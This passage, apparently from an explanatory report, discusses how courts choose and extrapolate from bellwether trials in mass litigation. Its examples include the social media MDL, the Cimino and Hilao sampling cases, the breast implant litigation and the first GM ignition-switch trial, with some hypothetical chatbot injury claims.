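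Neither slate was very unusual by this measure. Six people drawn at random from a docket that is 80% female will all be female about 26% of the time, and three or fewer will be female about 10% of the time. But the combined pool's balance depended on every pick staying in it, and three of the defendants' six picks became ineligible within days. Two of these plaintiffs refused to let the California court try their cases, as the Supreme Court's decision in *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998) allows. The third apparently intended to drop the case.

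The judge adopted the remaining nine cases, six of which the plaintiffs had picked. The remaining pool was entirely female if the three plaintiffs no longer in it were the boys, and 67% female if they were girls.

The defendants complained that this put them at a disadvantage. By late May, two of their picks had dropped their suits, and two more, along with two school districts, had objected to a trial in California. In *Case Management Order No. 14* (2024), Judge Gonzalez Rogers offered to hold those four trials in the plaintiffs' home districts, so the defendants kept the plaintiffs who had objected and replaced only the two who had dropped their suits. She refused the defendants' request for an extra strike.

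The school district picks did not balance nearly as well. A little over a quarter of the eligible districts had more than 20,000 students, and just under a quarter had fewer than 2,000. The defendants chose one small district, three medium ones and two large ones, close to the actual proportions. The plaintiffs chose five large districts and one medium one with just over 2,000 students. They had concentrated on getting a range of poorer and richer districts, measured by how many students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. Seven of the 12 picks, or 58%, were therefore large districts, about twice their share of the docket. The court adopted these picks as well.

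### What a balanced pool can hide

A pool can match the docket on gender and still be badly unrepresentative in other ways. The first row of the table below is real. The other two are invented and assume that half of all plaintiffs had depression before they used social media and that half used it late into the night.

| | Docket | Plaintiffs' six picks | Defendants' six picks | Combined pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
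| Female | 80% | 6 | 3 | 75% |
| Earlier depression | 50% | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| Heavy use at night | 50% | 6 | 0 | 50% |

The combined pool looks excellent but includes no one who had earlier depression and also used social media heavily at night. Such people might be a quarter of the docket or more. If the juries found for the heavy users and against the light users with earlier depression, nobody could tell whether the verdicts depended on the amount of use or on the earlier illness. Someone might also conclude that boys have weak claims, because all three boys in the pool had been depressed before.

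Song argues more generally that each side looks for cases in which every fact favours it, so the trials show what happens to the best and worst combinations of facts and reveal little about any single fact. More careful matching can't solve the problem in a small pool. Gonzalez Rogers listed five important features of the personal-injury plaintiffs: the platforms they used, the age at which they started, gender, geography and type of injury. Even if each had only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and a pool of 12 could contain at most 12 of them. Song cites a statistical rule of thumb that calls for at least ten observations for each quantity estimated, and by that rule a trial pool of five is too small to estimate even one.

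Severity is hard to balance because the same diagnosis can affect two people very differently. One plaintiff with an eating disorder may recover after a few months, while another spends years in and out of hospital.

The recorded facts can also be wrong. Some fact sheets in MDL 3047 listed a plaintiff as using the platforms for more than 24 hours a day. In eight of the 12 personal-injury cases first proposed, the plaintiffs later tried to correct details such as which platforms they had used or how old they were when they started. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that people had to remember their daily use from up to ten years earlier, and that the companies had better records.

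The strength of the evidence is even harder to balance, because it does not appear on a fact sheet. It depends on things like whether a doctor wrote down what the patient said at the time, or whether a parent will be believable in court. Lawyers learn some of this about their own clients before they choose cases, and the other side usually learns it later.

### Drawing cases at random

A random draw handles unrecorded features better than matching does, because nobody has to know which features matter. Over many draws, the selected cases have the same mix of strong and weak evidence as the docket. Neither side can influence which cases are chosen. Song argues that each trial also becomes less of a showpiece, so both sides have less reason to overspend on it or to settle it just to avoid a bad verdict.

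But a court draws only one small sample. If half the cases on the docket have strong evidence and half have weak evidence, a random sample of five will include at least four of the same kind 38% of the time.

Eldon Fallon, a federal judge in Louisiana who ran the litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, opposes random selection for a similar reason. Drug and Device Law Blog's *Building a Better Bellwether* (2021) quotes his objection that there is "no guarantee" that the chosen cases will "adequately represent the major variables". In MDL 3047, for example, 13% of plaintiffs make claims involving suicide, so a random pool of 12 would contain no such case about 19% of the time. A random trial pool of five would contain none about half the time, and the parties would then have to value the most serious claims without having seen a jury consider one.

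The blog, written by defence lawyers, replies that random selection seems to work badly only because most MDL plaintiffs have "non-triable, worthless cases". This does not answer Fallon, because even if every claim on the docket were sound, five random draws would still miss a group of that size half the time. But the reply does identify a separate problem. Song calculates that if only 20 of 100 claims have merit, there is a 9.5% chance that ten random trials will all involve claims without merit. With four trials, which is closer to what courts often manage, the chance is about 40%. The parties would then learn that the docket contains many bad claims, but almost nothing about what the good ones are worth. Song proposes using fact sheets to remove clearly baseless claims before the draw.

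*Bellwether Trial Selection in Multi-District Litigation* (2014), by Loren Brown, Matthew Holian and Arindam Ghosh, compared random draws with lawyers' choices in two MDLs over drugs. It used an earlier litigation over similar claims to work out which facts affect what a claim is worth. The method was based on the settlement grid, a table that assigns money to facts such as the type of injury or an earlier illness. A grid can be written as an equation that gives each fact a weight, so researchers can compare groups of cases that have never gone to trial. As Song describes the results, the plaintiffs' lead lawyers had picked a high proportion of people with no underlying health conditions. Such people make good plaintiffs because the defendant has nothing else to blame for the injury. Randomly selected cases were, in the article's words, "more like many other cases in the docket".

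Plaintiffs' lawyers predictably pick good plaintiffs, and the study covers only two drug litigations. It is better evidence against letting one side choose than against the system in MDL 3047, where both sides chose. Brown and Holian are defense lawyers for drug companies, as are many other supporters of random selection, and a random draw from a docket full of weak claims will mostly produce cases that defendants can win. Song, a state government lawyer with a doctorate in science, reaches much the same conclusion as Brown and Holian from statistical theory and points out that lawyers' picks can distort the result in either direction.

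### The case for letting lawyers choose

Lawyers who have worked on many mass torts have a good idea of which facts sway a jury, and they know their own clients' cases far better than a judge does. People may also find a result easier to accept if their side helped choose the cases.

There is also a statistical argument for letting each side pick its best cases, which Edward Cheng made in *When 10 Trials Are Better than 1000* (2012). One way to estimate the average weight of the eggs in a basket is to weigh the largest and the smallest and take the midpoint. If most eggs are medium-sized and the rest are spread evenly on both sides, this works better than weighing two eggs at random. When each side picks its best cases, the court sees the top and bottom of the range, and the average should lie halfway between them.

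Song objects that a claim's value, unlike an egg's size, can't be known until a jury decides it. Claim values are also skewed, because they can't fall below zero and have no clear upper limit. Studies of ordinary injury suits find many small awards, a few very large ones and many plaintiffs who get nothing.

Suppose a docket has 100 claims. A jury would award nothing in 60 of them, $100,000 in 30, $500,000 in nine and $5 million in one, so the average award is $125,000. Suppose also that the lawyers can predict each claim's award perfectly.

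| Cases chosen | Average award |
|---|---|
| All 100 claims | $125,000 |
| Six picks by each side | $625,000 |
| The same 12 after each side strikes one | $250,000 |
| Random 12 that miss the $5 million claim (88% of draws) | about $76,000 |
| Random 12 that include it (12% of draws) | about $486,000 |

The average award among the lawyers' picks is five times the true average, because the highest awards are much further above the true average than the lowest are below it. Random draws give the right average over many repetitions, but any one draw of 12 will probably be too low and will occasionally be far too high. Real lawyers predict less well than these, and a defendant may quietly settle the $5 million case before a jury hears it, so the average from a real docket could be too high or too low.

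Asking the lawyers to choose cases fairly does not help much. In the litigation over the General Motors ignition switch, Judge Jesse Furman told both sides to choose a representative sample and avoid cases with unusual facts, but admitted that the court "cannot police this request". According to JD Supra's *Lessons from GM Bellwether Selection*, plaintiffs can also drop the cases the defendant has picked until one suits them. A plaintiff whose case is dropped may give up the claim for good, but the lead lawyers may be willing to lose a weak case. In the litigation over Fosamax, a drug for bone loss, a 2007 order reduced the incentive to drop cases by letting the opposing side choose the replacement.

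### Strikes and picks by the judge

Strikes are an easy way to limit the damage from one-sided picks, because each side can remove the other's case that it considers most extreme without having to prove anything. In the invented docket above, the defendants strike the $5 million claim, the plaintiffs strike a worthless one, and the average falls from $625,000 to $250,000.

The result is still twice the true figure because a strike can only remove cases from the pool. It cannot add the ordinary cases that nobody picked, so all 30 of the $100,000 claims are still missing. A side may also strike a case because its evidence is unusually clear, and the court then loses a trial that would have been informative about the product. The extra strike that the defendants wanted in MDL 3047 would have let them remove one more of the plaintiffs' strong cases, though they fairly complained that the plaintiffs'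 departures had spoiled the defendants' own selection.

Judges have no stake in the outcome, and can choose cases that raise a question many other cases share. They can also ensure that a serious but uncommon injury gets a trial, which a random draw may fail to do. But a judge learns about the cases mostly from the lawyers' briefs, and usually chooses from a list the lawyers drew up. Judge Gonzalez Rogers reserved the power to add three cases to each pool, but accepted the first proposals without adding any, even though the school district pool had so many large districts. Her final choice could make the trial pool more or less typical than the 12 cases it came from, but could not include a kind of plaintiff that neither side had proposed.

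Some courts combine random selection with selection by the parties. In the litigation over Benicar, a blood pressure drug, the court had more than 1,200 cases. It drew 30 at random and had the parties choose 20 of them, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. The lawyers could still leave out ten cases they disliked, but they could not search the whole docket for their ideal plaintiffs.

### Sorting the cases before the draw

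Fallon's objection is strongest against a single draw from the whole docket. In a stratified draw, the court sorts the cases into groups, called strata, and then draws at random within each. If suicide cases form their own group, at least one will be chosen. That case is still picked at random rather than by a lawyer, so the draw gives some protection against bias in severity, earlier illness and strength of evidence.

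Song recommends this whenever the court knows enough to form sensible groups. It works best when the claims within each group are worth similar amounts and the groups differ widely from one another. Song cites courts that have sorted claims by level of exposure in a suit over chemicals, and by type of injury in the litigation over the contraceptive pills Yasmin and Yaz. An obvious way to sort the ChatGPT cases would be by the model version each person used.

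A court doesn't have to fix all the groups at the start. Song suggests drawing the next five trials from younger plaintiffs if eight of the first ten happened to involve people over 65 and age seemed to affect the verdicts. But each extra group requires more trials, so a court with only five can't sort the cases by injury, age, platform and earlier illness at once. It has to decide which of these matters most before it has seen a verdict.

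If a court deliberately overrepresents a small group of cases in the first trials, anyone who uses the verdicts to value the remaining claims has to adjust for that. For example, if suicide cases are 13% of the docket but two of the five trials, a simple average of the verdicts gives them about three times their proper weight.

Another approach still draws a single random sample but tries to reduce the risk that it is unrepresentative. *A Modified Approach to Random Selection of Bellwether Cases*, by Holian, Rothman and Toniatti, proposes a version meant to keep the sample close to the docket's average. A court could get a similar effect by having a computer draw 1,000 possible pools, discarding those that differ too much from the docket on recorded features, and choosing one of the rest at random.

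Song proposes that courts run a simulation to decide how many trials to hold. A computer would create an artificial docket of the right size, with many low-value claims and a few very valuable ones. It would then draw thousands of random samples of each size, such as five or ten cases, and record how far each sample's average fell from the docket's true average. The simulation could also assume that some of the strongest cases settle before trial. The court would then pick a number of trials at which the likely error was acceptable for the cost.

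*Herding Sheep-Shaped Cats* sets out this procedure for courts but does not report results from running it, so it gives no figures on how much better a stratified draw would do than lawyers' picks. Those figures would depend heavily on the values the court put into the artificial docket. For a new kind of injury, such as a breakdown after months of conversation with a chatbot, there are hardly any verdicts to base those values on. The simulation would still be useful for comparing several guesses, and it costs almost nothing next to a single trial.

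### The Los Angeles pool

California's state courts are handling social media cases in a separate coordinated proceeding in Los Angeles under Judge Carolyn Kuhl. It reached juries early. The first plaintiff won against Meta and Google, and the second dropped the claim against Meta just before trial, as reported in Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny*. On 29 June 2026 Kuhl approved a plan for the third wave, a pool of 24 plaintiffs organised by type of injury. The categories include sleep disorders, body dysmorphia and eating disorders, and the defendants had tried to narrow them, according to Daily Journal's *Broader bellwether pool for social media addiction litigation* (2026).

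Like a stratified draw, a pool built this way cannot leave out a listed injury by accident. But the cases within each category may not be typical. If lawyers choose the eating disorder cases, they can pick the most or least severe, as they can in an unsorted pool. The categories also overlap. In the federal litigation, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that people who alleged body dysmorphia or sleep disorders almost always alleged another qualifying injury too. A girl with insomnia and anorexia could fill a place in either category, and a verdict in her favour would not show which injury had persuaded the jury.

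The two sides later disagreed about when to narrow the pool. The plaintiffs wanted to do it before paying for expert reports on people who might never have a trial. Kuhl wanted the reports finished first because they would give a better picture of each claim, according to Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*. Finishing the reports first is expensive, but it lets the court compare medical histories and evidence of cause before choosing cases, without having to rely on what people wrote on a form.

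Three more cases in the pool had to be set aside because the lawyers could not reach the plaintiffs. Some people who stop answering their lawyers may have lost interest in a weak claim, and others may be too ill to take part, so their absence could make the pool look either stronger or weaker than the docket.

Kuhl scheduled the next trial for 28 October 2026, with two children's claims before the same jury. Trying the claims together costs less than holding two separate trials but provides less information, because an unusually generous or sceptical jury will affect both verdicts.

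## Projecting from tried cases to all cases

After juries have decided a few cases, the parties have to work out what the verdicts imply for thousands of untried claims. How far a finding applies to those claims depends on whether it concerns the product, the group of claimants or one person.

A finding about the product, such as the Horizon judgment, can apply to everyone who used the same version. A court can also estimate the share of valid claims and the average damages from a random sample, because both describe the group as a whole. But a sample of other people's cases can't settle specific causation, which is whether the product harmed a particular person. If juries find that a chatbot caused the breakdown in 60 of 100 randomly chosen cases, it probably caused about 60% of the breakdowns on the docket. That estimate helps lawyers negotiate a total, but it doesn't identify which plaintiffs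 the chatbot harmed, and it doesn't cover users who never sued.

### How far off an average can be

Suppose ten trials, drawn at random from 3,000 claims, produce an average award of $1.3 million. Multiplying by 3,000 gives a total of $3.9 billion. Another ten trials would have given a different average, partly because the claims differ and partly because juries do. As Song points out, each verdict is only one of several that reasonable juries might have reached in the same case. The standard error measures how far such averages typically fall from the true one:

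**standard error = (s/√n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))**

Here n is the number of trials, N is the number of claims, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the awards vary. The second factor, the finite-population correction, reduces the error because the tried cases are part of the total and their values are known.

If s is $2 million, the first factor is about $632,000. The correction, 0.9985, has almost no effect. For ten trials, multiplying the standard error by 2.26 gives a 95% interval of roughly ±$1.4 million on the average and ±$4.3 billion on the total, so the claims could be worth between nothing and $8.2 billion. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, narrowing the interval on the average to ±$200,000 would take about 340 trials.

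Sorting the claims by severity before drawing the sample reduces the error. Suppose 600 of the claims involve severe injuries and average $4.5 million, while the other 2,400 average $500,000, and the standard deviation within each group is $1.2 million. If the court draws two severe cases and eight others, every possible sample has the same mix as the full set of claims, and the gap between the groups no longer adds to the error. The interval narrows to about ±$0.9 million on the average and ±$2.6 billion on the total, which is still far too wide to set a price.

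When awards are skewed, even these intervals miss the true average more often than they should. Suppose the 3,000 claims have the same mix as the earlier invented docket of 100, in which 90% of claims were worth $100,000 or less and a few large ones raised the average to $125,000. About 35% of random samples of ten will contain no award above $100,000, and the usual 95% interval from those samples will lie entirely below the true average. The interval will therefore contain the true average only about 65% of the time instead of 95%, and nearly all of its misses will be too low.

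No formula can correct for biased selection when each claim's chance of being selected is unknown. If lawyers' choices push the average up by $1 million, ten trials will give about $2.3 million instead of $1.3 million, with a wide interval that may still include the true average. With 300 trials chosen the same way, the interval would shrink to about ±$200,000 around the wrong number. A statistician can reweight a sample that deliberately includes too many severe cases if the chances of selection are known, but nobody knows them when a lawyer has picked a case for its sympathetic witness.

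### Cimino: 160 trials for 2,298 claims

The most ambitious attempt to project from tried cases to untried ones came in *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc.* (1990), an asbestos class action in the Eastern District of Texas, in Beaumont. Judge Robert Parker wrote that 448 class members had died waiting for trial, and he calculated that trying the remaining cases in groups of ten, one group a week, would take four and a half years.

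Under Parker's plan, one jury decided the common questions, such as whether the insulation was defective because it lacked an adequate warning, and tried the full cases of ten representatives. The court then sorted the claims by disease and drew 160 at random, and two more juries set damages for those. Each remaining plaintiff would receive the average for their disease. The Fifth Circuit's *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc* (1998), the appeal decision, gives the results:

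| Disease | Claims | Sampled | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma | 32 | 15 | $1,224,333 |
| Lung cancer | 186 | 25 | $545,200 |
| Other cancers | 58 | 20 | $917,785 |
| Asbestosis | 1,050 | 50 | $543,783 |
| Pleural disease | 972 | 50 | $558,900 |

The averages include 12 verdicts of zero and 35 awards that the judge had reduced. The tried cases were a far better sample than an ordinary set of bellwether trials. The court tried nearly half the mesothelioma claims, so the finite-population correction cuts the standard error for that disease by about a quarter. Rare diseases were overrepresented in the sample, so a plain average of all 160 awards would have been about $659,000, compared with a properly weighted $569,000. The plan avoided this error by applying each disease's average only to claims for that disease.

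Average awards were slightly higher for pleural disease, which affects the lining of the lungs, than for lung cancer, even though pleural disease is usually much milder. Either the averages were noisy or the juries were responding to something other than the diagnosis.

The plan's more serious weakness was that Judge Parker told the damages juries to assume that every plaintiff had been exposed to enough asbestos to fall ill. No jury decided whether products made by Pittsburgh Corning, the main remaining defendant, had harmed any of the 160 plaintiffs. Parker had planned to have a jury decide which trades at 22 worksites had been exposed to which products. Instead, the parties agreed to assign Pittsburgh Corning 10% of the responsibility at every worksite, but the defendants kept the right to challenge the whole method on appeal.

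After the trials, the court spent one day checking whether the sample was representative. A statistician compared the sampled and unsampled claims on 12 features, including age, smoking and trade, and found them similar. But the plaintiffs' lawyers had supplied the data, and the statistician had to guess what "total years of exposure" meant. None of the experts testified that the damages were representative. Because the sample was drawn at random, these gaps matter less than if lawyers had picked the cases.

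The Fifth Circuit rejected the plan in 1998. It held that Texas law requires proof of causation and damages for "individuals, not groups", and that the Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution entitles the defendant to have a jury decide both. A larger sample would not have met either requirement. The court reversed the five projected judgments before it. It also reversed 143 judgments in sampled cases, because no jury had decided what caused those plaintiffs' illnesses.

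### Hilao: 137 claims for 9,541

Two years earlier, another federal appeals court had approved a similar method. The Ninth Circuit's *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (1996) concerned Filipinos whom the military had tortured, killed or made to disappear under President Ferdinand Marcos. A jury had already found Marcos's estate liable. Of 10,059 claims, the trial judge rejected 518 as invalid on their face, and a computer drew 137 of the remaining 9,541 at random. Sol Schreiber, an expert whom the judge had appointed, reviewed testimony from these claimants and recommended rejecting six claims, or 4.4%. Schreiber rounded this up to 5% and applied it to every category:

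| | Torture | Summary execution | Disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims after first screening | 5,193 | 3,404 | 944 |
| Claims left after the 5% deduction | 4,933 | 3,234 | 897 |
| Average award in the sample | $51,719 | $128,515 | $107,853 |
| Projected total | $255.1 million | $415.6 million | $96.7 million |

The three totals add up to about $767 million. The jury could accept, change or reject these figures. It rejected only two of the 137 sampled claims and departed from Schreiber's recommendations 46 times, but adopted the recommended totals for everyone else. This was inconsistent, since the jury's own verdicts implied that only about 1.5% of claims were invalid, and on that point it favoured the estate.

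Judge Pamela Rymer, who dissented, noted that the claimants' statistician would normally have wanted 384 claims to estimate the share that were valid to within five percentage points. The standard error of a share p estimated from n claims is about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is one half, the case that requires 384 claims. The statistician expected most claims to be valid, and if about 90% are, 137 claims are enough for the same precision. Six invalid claims out of 137 are consistent with a true invalid rate of roughly 2% to 9%. An error of four percentage points would have changed the total by about $32 million, or 4%.

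The average awards were probably less certain than the share of valid claims. The average for disappearances came from only 17 people, but the estate did not challenge the averages on appeal. The sample may also have been biased because 13 of its 137 claimants were substitutes from backup lists for people the lawyers could not reach. If invented claims were more common among the people who could not be reached, the sample overstated the share of valid claims.

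The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the estate's only real interest was in the total it had to pay, and that thousands of separate hearings would have made the claims impossible to resolve. Rymer replied that the question was "which people, and how much", and that the estate was entitled to a real trial on it. The majority called the method unorthodox and relied on the case's extraordinary facts. The damages probably exceeded the estate's known assets, so more precise awards might not have increased what anyone received. The estate had also stayed away from the sampled claimants' depositions and not raised the Seventh Amendment.

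### Chevron: the best fifteen and the worst fifteen

In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Chevron U.S.A., Inc.* (1997), about 3,000 plaintiffs blamed an oil waste pit from the 1920s for contaminating their part of Houston. The trial judge planned to let each side choose 15 plaintiffs and to use their trial to decide whether Chevron was liable to everyone. Parker, who had run the Cimino trials before joining the appeals court, wrote the opinion, calling the plan a trial of the "best" and "worst" cases and "not a bellwether trial".

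The court let the 30 trials go ahead but barred the judge from using the results against anyone else. Before projecting from the tried cases, a judge must find that they represent the rest, usually from statistical evidence. Parker wrote that the sample must be random and large enough to give the desired level of confidence. Chevron had been willing to accept a properly drawn sample.

Judge Edith Jones agreed that this plan was unacceptable, but doubted that even a perfect sample could bind people whose cases had not gone to trial. The Cimino decision the next year came close to her view and treated Parker's support for sampling as non-binding. Neither decision prevents parties from settling because of unrepresentative verdicts. Jones warned that such verdicts would create "enormous momentum for settlement", which an appeal could not undo.

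### What the Supreme Court allows

In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a plan much like Hilao's. Women who worked at Wal-Mart had sued over pay and promotions. The lower court had suggested deciding a sample of their claims, applying the share of valid claims to the whole class and multiplying by the average award. The Supreme Court called this "Trial by Formula". Under discrimination law, an employer can avoid paying an individual by showing that it had a lawful reason for its decision about her. The justices held unanimously that a rule about class actions can't take that defence away, though they split 5–4 on other parts of the case.

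Five years later the court accepted a sample in a dispute over wages. Tyson Foods had not recorded how long workers at a pork plant spent putting on and taking off protective gear. The workers added averages from an expert's time study to their timesheets, such as 21.25 minutes for the kill department, according to Justia's *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). The court asked whether each worker could have relied on the same study when suing alone. They could have, because the study filled the gap left by the employer's missing records. The women at Wal-Mart worked under many managers without a common policy, so a sample of their colleagues would have proved little in an individual suit, as Faegre Drinker (2016) explains.

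Averages remained imprecise after the Tyson decision. The Federalist Society's *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* reports that the experts' figures supported about $6.7 million, but the jury awarded $2.9 million without explaining how it reached that figure. Some workers may have been owed nothing, because even with the added minutes they had not worked more than 40 hours in any week. It was therefore hard to tell who should share the money.

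The court refused to set general rules for statistical evidence, so sampling remains possible in other kinds of case. But it would rarely prove specific causation in an injury suit. Workers who put on similar gear in the same plant take similar amounts of time, but one user's breakdown is weak evidence of why another user fell ill.

### The case for averages

Supporters of sampling argue that it can be more accurate than individual trials, as well as cheaper. Michael Saks and Peter Blanck made this argument in *Justice Improved* (1992), and Edward Cheng developed it in *When 10 Trials Are Better than 1000*. A single verdict depends partly on which jury hears the case, and averaging many verdicts on similar claims cancels out much of that variation.

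Suppose the true values of a group of claims have a standard deviation of $50,000, and a jury's error in valuing any one claim has a standard deviation of $200,000. If every claimant has a trial, the typical error is $200,000. If the court tries 100 claims at random and pays everyone else the average award, the typical error is about $54,000. But if the true values have a standard deviation of $500,000, paying the average produces a typical error of about $500,000, much worse than the $200,000 from individual trials.

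Averaging verdicts therefore works when juries disagree more than the claims differ. This is hard to check because courts almost never try the same case before several juries. Chatbot injuries probably vary too much for a single average to suit every claim, but an average within a narrow group, such as people with similar injuries from the same model version, might do better than one jury.

Alexandra Lahav adds that people with similar injuries should receive similar awards, which separate juries often fail to provide. In *Bellwether Trials* (2008), Lahav also argues that a defendant has no legitimate interest in how plaintiffs divide the money. This answers some of a defendant's complaints, but not the complaint that the total includes people the defendant never harmed. It also doesn't answer the complaints of a badly injured plaintiff who receives an average award.

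Opponents such as Jones and Rymer believe a court must consider a person's own case before taking their money or extinguishing their claim, so they would object even if the average were more accurate. Voluntary settlements largely avoid this objection, which is one reason Song would use bellwether trials only to estimate a lump sum, and would divide it among the plaintiffs using other information.

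The legal objection does not apply to someone who is only evaluating a system. A regulator that uses a random sample of conversations to estimate how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice is not deciding any user's claim, so it does not have to give anyone a jury trial.

The statistical objections still apply in full. As a safety study, the Cimino trials would have had the advantage of a random sample, but they could not have shown how much disease Pittsburgh Corning caused, because the juries had to assume that every plaintiff was exposed. Like the 30 plaintiffs in Chevron, the conversations that users choose to report are not a random sample, even if there are a million of them.

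## Why early cases can mislead

People usually learn about a possible systemic failure from its first few lawsuits, long before anyone examines a random sample of cases. Those lawsuits can give a false picture for four separate reasons:

- People with the worst or most sympathetic injuries tend to sue first.
- A few law firms choose which clients to represent and which cases to push forward.
- Each side can settle or drop cases that would hurt it at trial.
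- Another jury might have decided the same case differently.

Holding more trials averages out differences between juries, but it does not correct for who sues, which clients lawyers accept or which cases end before trial.

Suppose a faulty chatbot has harmed 1,000 people: 900 mildly, 90 seriously and ten fatally. In the first year, 0.1% of the mildly harmed sue, along with 2% of the seriously harmed and half of the bereaved families. That produces about eight lawsuits, five of them over deaths, although deaths are 1% of the harms. The complaints would be unrepresentative even if every one were accurate. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings, so they have good reason to start with the largest claims. Smaller claims become worth bringing once lawyers have obtained the company's documents through the early cases.

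### Which disputes reach a jury

George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out the standard account of how settlement filters cases in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, with some error. Suppose a claim would bring $1 million if it succeeded, and a trial would cost each side $100,000:

| Claim | Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Least the plaintiff will accept | Most the defendant will pay | Result |
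|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 85% | $850,000 | $950,000 | Settlement |
| Close | 65% | 40% | $550,000 | $500,000 | Trial |
| Weak | 15% | 5% | $50,000 | $150,000 | Settlement |

If settling costs nothing, a trial happens only when

**plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > combined trial costs ÷ award**

Here a case goes to trial only if the two sides' estimates differ by more than 20 percentage points. Such disagreements are rare when the evidence clearly favours one side, so most trials involve close cases. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' success rate at trial approaches 50%, whether most of the original claims were sound or baseless.

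Later tests did not support a universal 50% rule. Theodore Eisenberg (1990) rejected it for many types of federal case. *Civil Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts* (Lynn Langton and Thomas Cohen, 2008) reports that plaintiffs in American state courts in 2005 won 64% of motor vehicle trials but only 23% of medical malpractice trials. The broader idea of selection found more support. Joel Waldfogel (1995) found that trial rates and plaintiffs' win rates were related in the way the model predicts. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee showed in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that, under the main theories of settlement, plaintiffs should still win more trials when the law moves in their favour. Success rates at trial therefore carry some information, but they are a poor estimate of the share of all claims that are valid.

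Priest and Klein also recognised that their prediction changes when one side has more at stake, which is common in bellwether trials. Suppose that losing the close case above would add $2 million to the price of the defendant's other pending claims. The defendant would then pay up to 40% of $3 million plus the $100,000 trial cost, or $1.3 million, and the case would settle. It would offer no more than $250,000 for a claim it thought it had only a 5% chance of losing. Juries would mostly see cases that the defendant expected to win, and the product would look safer than it was.

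Plaintiffs' lawyers with thousands of clients may drop a weak case because a public defeat lowers the value of all their cases. In the litigation over the diabetes drug Byetta, a California judge drew 25 cases at random, and only six remained after the parties had exchanged evidence, according to *Lessons from GM Bellwether Selection*, an article by lawyers who represented the drug's manufacturer. The article takes the dismissals as a sign that many claims on the docket were weak. Someone who followed only the trials would not have known about the dismissals.

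### Breast implants

Surgeons began using silicone gel breast implants in 1962, before American law required manufacturers to prove that such devices were safe. By the early 1990s, perhaps a million or more American women had them. Some developed connective tissue diseases, such as lupus and scleroderma, and suspected that leaking silicone had disturbed their immune systems.

Juries accepted this explanation before scientists had tested it properly. In 1984 a jury in San Francisco awarded Maria Stern about $1.7 million against Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer. Her lawyers had found internal documents in which employees worried about leaks and inadequate testing. In December 1991 another San Francisco jury awarded Mariann Hopkins $7.3 million. A year later a Houston jury awarded Pamela Johnson $25 million against a different manufacturer.

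The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for a halt to implant sales in January 1992. In April it restricted silicone implants to clinical studies, mainly for women who needed reconstruction after surgery. Its commissioner, David Kessler, explained that the manufacturers had failed to prove the implants safe. That is different from finding that the implants caused disease, but many people took the restriction as confirmation that they did. Individual lawsuits against Dow Corning rose from 137 at the end of 1991 to more than 12,000 two years later. Stimulated reporting probably contributed to the increase.

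Marcia Angell, then an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explained in *Science on Trial* (1996) why thousands of sick women were weak evidence that breast implants caused their illnesses. If 1% of America's 100 million adult women had implants and 1% had a connective tissue disease, about 10,000 would have both by coincidence. Lawyers could therefore find many such women even if implants didn't cause the disease.

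In 1994 the manufacturers agreed to a global settlement of $4.25 billion. A woman with one of the listed diseases could receive between $105,000 and $1.4 million without proving that her implants had caused it. About 440,000 women registered, far more than the fund could pay at the promised rates. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995 and the settlement collapsed. The other large manufacturers negotiated a smaller settlement. Dow Corning's own plan, worth about $3.2 billion, did not take effect until 2004.

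The first good comparative evidence also appeared in 1994, when Sherine Gabriel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 who did not. Five of the women with implants and ten of the others developed connective tissue diseases, almost exactly the same rate. With so few cases, the study could not rule out a nearly threefold increase in risk, but larger studies also found no substantial increase. The main exception was a 1996 survey of about 400,000 female health professionals led by Charles Hennekens. Women with implants reported these diseases 24% more often, but the survey relied on self-reports made after years of publicity.

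Judge Sam Pointer, who ran the federal litigation, appointed four independent scientists in 1996 to review the evidence: an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. After two years they reported no convincing link between the implants and connective tissue or other immune disease. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, reached a similar conclusion in *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999).

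The institute also found that the implants often caused local harm. Scar tissue could tighten around an implant and make the breast hard and painful. Some implants ruptured or became infected, and many women needed further operations. In a follow-up of the 749 Mayo patients, about a quarter needed surgery for a complication. Lori Brown and colleagues at the FDA (2000) took MRI scans of 344 women in Alabama, most of whom had had their implants for well over a decade, and found a rupture in about two thirds.

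The alarm was therefore false about connective tissue disease but right about the implants' durability. The company documents that angered juries were good evidence of leaks and poor testing, but they could not show that silicone caused lupus. Silicone implants returned to general sale in 2006. In 2011 the FDA warned of a possible link with a rare cancer of the immune system, which doctors later tied mainly to implants with a textured surface. This was a real systemic risk, but a different one from the risk at issue in the lawsuits of the 1990s.

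### The first General Motors trial

The first federal bellwether trial over the General Motors ignition switch made a real defect look doubtful. When the trial opened in January 2016, GM had already recalled the cars, admitted to federal prosecutors that it had concealed the fault, and agreed to pay $900 million.

The plaintiff, an Oklahoma postal worker named Robert Scheuer, said the airbags in his Saturn Ion had failed to open in a 2014 crash. He also claimed that his injuries had affected his memory, so that he mislaid a cheque and his family lost their new house. During the trial, GM produced evidence that Scheuer had altered a document to show he had money for the house. Judge Jesse Furman warned that the evidence was very damaging. Scheuer dropped the case within two weeks of the trial's start and received nothing.

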